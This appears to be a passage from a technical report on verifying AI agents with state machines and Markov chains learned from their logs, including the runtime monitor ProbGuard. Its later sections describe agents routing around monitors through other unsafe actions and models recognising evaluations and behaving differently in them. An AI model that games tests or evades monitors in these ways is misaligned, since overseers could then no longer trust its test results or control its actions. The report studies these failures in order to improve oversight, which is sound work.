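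Language models usually sample their words at random, so the engineer also has to repeat every query. An action with a probability of 5% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 59 runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Running every query 59 times makes about four million runs. At one minute each, they would take seven and a half years in sequence, or about four weeks on 100 parallel copies.

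Even then, the engineer would miss such an action in about one query in 20. To be 95% confident about all the queries together, the engineer would need to run each one 276 times, for a total of 18.5 million runs.

L# needed only between *kn* and 4*kn* queries on real software. Here that would be 1,680 to 6,720 queries, or roughly 100,000 to 400,000 runs if each query is repeated 59 times. Equivalence queries would add to that total, and they took most of the effort even for deterministic programs. The estimate also treats all 42 symbols as inputs, although many of them are the agent's own actions. The engineer can choose only what users write and what tools return, and has to make both believable.

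Resetting an agent is also much harder than resetting a recurrent network. The agent may have changed a booking, sent an email or edited files. The engineer must undo all of this before the next query, or build a simulated copy of every service the agent uses.

Logs avoid most of these costs because agents produce them in normal use. But they contain no negative examples, so Gold's theorem applies.

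### One state for each kind of step

Cho and colleagues collected about 32,000 runs from twelve public datasets on coding, web browsing, desktop and phone apps, customer service and teams of agents. Their mapper turns each message into one of 6 to 42 symbols, which they call activities. The activity is usually the name of the tool the agent called, so the mapping discards most of the message's content. In one coding dataset, a single activity covers every command the agent types into a terminal, whether it lists a folder or deletes one.

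They extract the machine in three steps:

1. Arrange the sequences of activities in a prefix tree.
2. Merge all nodes that the same activity leads to.
3. Delete every transition that occurred only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

For example, in the run *user, search, edit, search, execute*, both *search* nodes become one state, so the machine has a loop between *search* and *edit*. Each machine has one state for each activity plus a start state, which gives 7 to 43 states across the twelve datasets. Building a machine takes at most about a tenth of a second.

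Replay fitness on runs withheld from extraction was at least 0.997 for every dataset. The machines were also somewhat precise, rejecting every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled. They fit so well because agents' steps are very regular. In three datasets where Cho and colleagues measured this, knowing the previous activity removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

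They also used the machines to predict which runs would fail. For each run, they recorded how often it visited each state, how long the messages in each state were, how many errors occurred and how unusual the transitions were. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell failed runs from successful ones. They report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

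| Tasks | Runs | States | States with Alergia | AUROC for failure | Runs still accepted after removing one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 0.80 | 3% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 0.90 | 16% |
| Desktop use (AgentNet) | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Airline customer service | 800 | 18 | 23 | 0.86 | 23% |
| Retail customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 0.78 | 20% |
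| Telecom customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 0.94 | 39% |

Much of this accuracy does not come from the machine's structure. Replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than guessing. On the coding tasks, features based on the machine's states gave an AUROC only 0.02 higher than features computed from the sequences without a machine. A simple monitor for the same tasks raises an alarm about a third of the way through a run. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored, because 84% of the runs failed.

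"Failure" here usually means the agent did not complete its task. Only the ATBench dataset labels runs as safe or unsafe, and the AUROC on it was 0.89.

### Checking a rule on these machines

Each state in these machines records only the last activity, so the machine cannot represent whether the user gave approval earlier. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, and in half of them the user first approves deletions. The agent then lists the files in every run, and goes on to delete files in 400 of the 500 runs with approval and 10 of the 500 without it.

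Both groups pass through the same state, *list*, which leads to a deletion in 410 of 1,000 cases. If these frequencies are used as probabilities, the machine predicts an unapproved deletion in 20.5% of all runs (0.5 × 0.41), while the true figure is 1%. The extracted machine would be the same for an agent that ignored approvals and deleted files in 205 runs of each group, so a model checker cannot distinguish that agent from this fairly careful one.

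The last column of the table shows this weakness in real logs. When Cho and colleagues removed one step from a telecom run, the machine still accepted the result in 39% of cases. A rule like "authentication must precede data access" is meant to catch such skipped steps.

The engineer can fix this with a mapper that has memory. If it replaces *list* with *list, approved* and *list, not approved*, the same extraction method yields deletion rates of 80% and 2%. Each remembered fact can double the number of symbols, so three facts would turn 42 activities into as many as 336 symbols. Alergia can also distinguish some histories without new symbols, which may explain why it produces more states on these logs. Cho and colleagues consider the extra states a disadvantage because each state has less data. In their tests, failure prediction was worse with Alergia's machines on eight of nine datasets.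 But the extra states are necessary for checking a rule about history, which is a different task from predicting ordinary failures.

The third extraction step is also risky because it removes rare transitions. Before this step, the merged machine allows every run in the logs. Afterwards, if the agent deleted files at the start of a run only once, the machine no longer contains that transition. Dropping such an event as noise is reasonable for predicting typical behaviour, but an engineer checking safety should investigate it.

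### One machine for four language models

The customer-service logs come from four models released in 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. A machine built from all four models' logs replays each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, as expected, since each model contributed to it. A more informative result is that a machine built from one model's logs replays the other models' runs with an average fitness of 0.962 on airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom.

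Cho and colleagues conclude that tools, tasks and prompts shape these machines more than the language model does. Some transitions do not depend on the model. In the retail logs, for example, a request for order details always led to a reply from the database. Such transitions raise replay fitness without testing whether the machine imitates the policy.

The models differ more in how often they take each transition. When Cho and colleagues trained a failure predictor on one model's runs and applied it to another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786. A check of only which transitions are possible may therefore give the same result for four policies with different risks. To compare policies, the engineer needs transition probabilities and symbols for the choices on which the policies differ.

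### Symbols written by a language model

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to design the alphabet. They tested the method on HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that looks for security weaknesses in computers. The agent tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable test machines. The team recorded 20 runs on each machine, with at most 20 turns per run.

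A language model reads the logs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's responses. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then rereads each run and assigns every step a pair of categories, such as "checked permissions" and "found a weakness". Alergia turns the resulting sequences into one Markov chain for each test machine. Unlike Cho and colleagues' method, Alergia can create two states with the same label if the agent behaves differently after each.

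In one scenario, a faulty setting gave an ordinary user administrator rights. The Markov chain showed how often the agent took each step, which a single log cannot show. The agent usually started by gathering information, and one of these early steps often led to a badly formed command. Once it found the faulty setting, the agent exploited it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring first. All the paths the team observed ended in success.

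The chains also contain useful knowledge about the task. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned them into advice for a much smaller language model, which had succeeded in 3 of 60 runs without help. The best of four ways of giving the advice raised this to 17 of 60, while the worst lowered it to 1 of 60.

Twenty runs are very few for a safety check. Even if an agent succeeds in all 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Alergia's merging test is also weak with so little data. With α = 0.05 and 20 visits to each state, it could merge a state where the agent never takes a dangerous step with one where it takes that step 12 times out of 20.

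The categories are another source of error. ATLAS chooses them to be short and useful for explaining a strategy, so they may omit a fact that a safety rule depends on. The language model can also assign a step to the wrong category. The result of a check may then be wrong even if the model checker works correctly. To check a particular rule, an engineer should write the categories for its facts by hand and compare a sample of the language model's assignments with the raw logs.

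### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds its states from the rule being checked, and uses the stove rule as its main example. Experts write true-or-false predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and define which combinations are unsafe. The predicates' truth values at each moment of a recorded run form a state, and counts of the transitions between states give the probabilities of a Markov chain. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" lead to a state in which the stove is on, a probability of 16.85%.

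ProbGuard also accounts for transitions that were never observed. The experts list the transitions that cannot happen, and ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to each of the others. If the agent has visited a state 30 times and four transitions are possible from there, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. This is cautious, but it can greatly exaggerate the probability of a rare event.

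While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, ProbGuard intervenes if the probability is 0.86.

#### The sampling guarantee

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes for the computed probability to be within ten percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Their household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In driving, a car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so small errors in the chain can grow very large. They therefore use a weaker guarantee for driving, which covers only the property being monitored and needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

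They point out that the guarantee does not apply to the monitors they tested, because their experiments used 30 runs per scenario. A margin of ten percentage points would also be too wide for a rule that allows a 5% risk.

The guarantee assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current state in the chain. In the stove example, the third predicate is whether the time limit has passed. If the stove is on and the agent is away, the state is the same after one minute as after nine, so the predicted risk is also the same. More runs cannot correct this. In the driving tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid the problem by adding an automaton that counts down to each deadline. A language-model agent can also react to anything it has read earlier in a run, and experts would have to foresee which parts matter.

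#### Warnings and interventions

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on the safe runs and gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the average warning came less than a second ahead. Higher thresholds produced warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

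The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

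Warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3 kept about as much task completion but left twice as much unsafe behaviour. Even a rough model can therefore make an agent safer. Unsafe behaviour remained at 14% with warnings, so a passing score from the monitor does not prove that a run is safe.

Cho and colleagues reimplemented ProbGuard on their own logs. They had no expert predicates for these tasks, so they used the last activity as the state, which makes the chain much like their own machine with probabilities attached. They then computed the risk of reaching activities that are common in failed runs. Even with the best of 20 settings for each dataset, the average AUROC was 0.64 on five datasets, compared with 0.82 for their classifier. This direct test shows that last-activity machines did poorly as models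 of risk, but it is not a fair test of ProbGuard, which depends on its predicates.

#### Related monitors

AgentGuard also builds probabilistic models of agents for verification. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that it relies on an abstraction that engineers define by hand, and they describe a method that uses decision trees to find predicates in an agent's logs.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks written security rules, given the error rates of the detectors that the rules depend on. The limit holds however the detectors' errors are related. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 2% of cases. The risk is 0.04% if their errors are independent but 2% if they fail on the same cases, so the limit must be 2%. ProbGuard's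 estimates come with no such guarantee if its assumptions are wrong.

### Limiting what an agent can remember

A different approach is to design the agent so that a small model of it exists. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by what the software around the language model lets them keep from one step to the next.

| What the agent can keep | Resulting model | Consequence for checking |
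|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of information | Markov chain or Markov decision process | Standard model checkers apply |
| A stack of unfinished tasks, where only the top one is accessible | Finite machine with a stack | Specialised methods can compute the chance of reaching a bad state |
| Unlimited text that it can reread and change | As powerful as any computer | No general algorithm exists |

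One example is an agent that books flights. In its simplest version, the software moves through fixed steps and stores a destination, a date and a budget. With five steps, 200 destinations, 365 dates and 20 budget levels, and if any field can be empty, there are about 7.7 million states. To check that the agent never books without the user's confirmation, it may be enough to record the step and whether each field is filled, which leaves 5 × 2³ = 40 states.

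In the theory, two situations can share a state only if the same moves are possible from both. This is enough to check rules about what can happen, such as a rule that the agent books only after the user has confirmed. If the software offers the booking tool only after confirmation, a model checker can prove this rule even if it treats every offered action as possible. The proof holds whatever the language model chooses, so there is no need to extract anything from its policy.

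Giving each move a single probability requires a stricter condition, that the move is equally likely in every situation the state covers. Suppose the software leaves confirmation to the language model, which skips it for 1% of flights to London and 5% of flights to Lagos. Both situations allow the same moves, but a state that records only "destination filled" has no single correct probability of skipping confirmation. The engineer has to record the destination as well, or use the interval from 1% to 5%.

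These results hold only if the software enforces the memory limit. The language model must see only the stored fields and the latest message, because anything else it can read could affect its choice. This restriction makes it possible to check an agent, but Koohestani and colleagues stress that it does not automatically make the agent safe.

#### What free-text memory changes

Many agents write notes to themselves and read them later. *Auto-GPT*, an early example, could store files without a fixed limit, and Koohestani and colleagues place such agents in the last row of the table. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision cannot carry out every possible computation, but that an agent built from such transformers can if it has a memory module, simple tools and a loop. The halting-problem argument then applies, so no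 algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever break a given rule.

Limiting storage makes the number of states finite again, but rarely small enough to search them all. A note of 1,000 characters, each with 100 possible values, can have 10²⁰⁰⁰ different contents. Limiting the number of steps also makes the questions decidable, but there may be far too many runs to search.

A mapper can reduce an agent's notes to a few facts, as ProbGuard does with a kitchen, but showing that those facts are sufficient is hard. Suppose an agent notes on Monday that the user "doesn't mind deletions", then reads the note on Friday and deletes a folder without asking. If no predicate covers that note, the state machine cannot represent why the agent behaves differently on Friday.

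Several agents that work together raise the same problem. Four agents with 40 memory states each have 2.56 million combined states, which a model checker may still manage. If the four share a file of unlimited size, together they can carry out any computation, even though each agent's own memory is fixed.

### When the logs no longer describe the agent

Logs have to be very large to contain rare behaviour. Cho and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that will contain every transition at least once. If a machine has *r* transitions and each appears in at least a share *p* of runs, the required number is

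(1/*p*) · ln(*r*/δ),

where δ is the accepted risk of missing any of them. For their coding agent, with 51 transitions, *p* = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 runs. For a transition that appears in one run in 10,000, it gives about 69,000. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and the engineer has to know *p* in advance. It also counts a transition as found after a single appearance, although the extraction method deletes most transitions that appear only once.

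A machine also goes out of date when a company replaces the language model, because the new model is a new policy even if the tools and prompt stay the same. Replay fitness may not reveal the change, since a machine built from one model's telecom logs replayed the other three models' logs with a fitness of 0.990. Comparing transition frequencies before and after the update is a better check. Rebuilding the machine takes less than a second, but collecting thousands of new runs takes much longer, and some of those runs may be harmful.

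Even a monitor's warnings can make the state machine obsolete, because they change what the agent reads. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A Markov chain learned from unmonitored runs may not contain those routes.

#### Models that recognise tests

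Some models can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the findings on test recognition.

According to the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, although it generally writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, therefore concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

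If a policy behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, the alphabet leaves out an input that affects the policy's actions. That input may have the same value in every membership query and test-suite log, so the extracted machine can match the policy on every test and still be wrong about its behaviour in use. More queries do not help, just as an engineer who always shows the household robot a full battery never learns what it does on a low one. The simulated services that make it possible to reset an agent may also make tests easier to recognise.

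Logs from real use are the best available remedy. An engineer can extract one machine from tests and another from real use, with the same alphabet, and compare how often the agent takes each action in matching states. If an agent never deletes files without approval in tests but does so in 1% of real runs, 299 real runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A difference does not prove that the agent recognised the tests, because real users also make different requests. The engineer can separate the two explanations by replaying real requests in the test environment. If the company monitors all real runs, this comparison cannot reveal behaviour that depends on whether the agent believes someone is monitoring it.

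### Verification of frontier agents

No published study appears to have used an extracted state machine to verify an agent based on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan as a whole. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They gave the lowest rating for certainty of evidence to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies.

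ProbGuard's household tests come closest to this report's topic, since they run a model checker on a Markov chain learned from an agent's behaviour. But the agent used a small model, and the tests included far fewer runs than ProbGuard's guarantee requires. Cho and colleagues used their state machines for prediction, and ATLAS used its Markov chains mainly to explain strategies and transfer them to smaller models.

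Engineers today can more realistically prove properties of the software around a frontier agent than of the agent itself. A rule enforced by that software, such as offering the booking tool only after confirmation, holds however the language model behaves, even if the model is updated or recognises when it is being tested.
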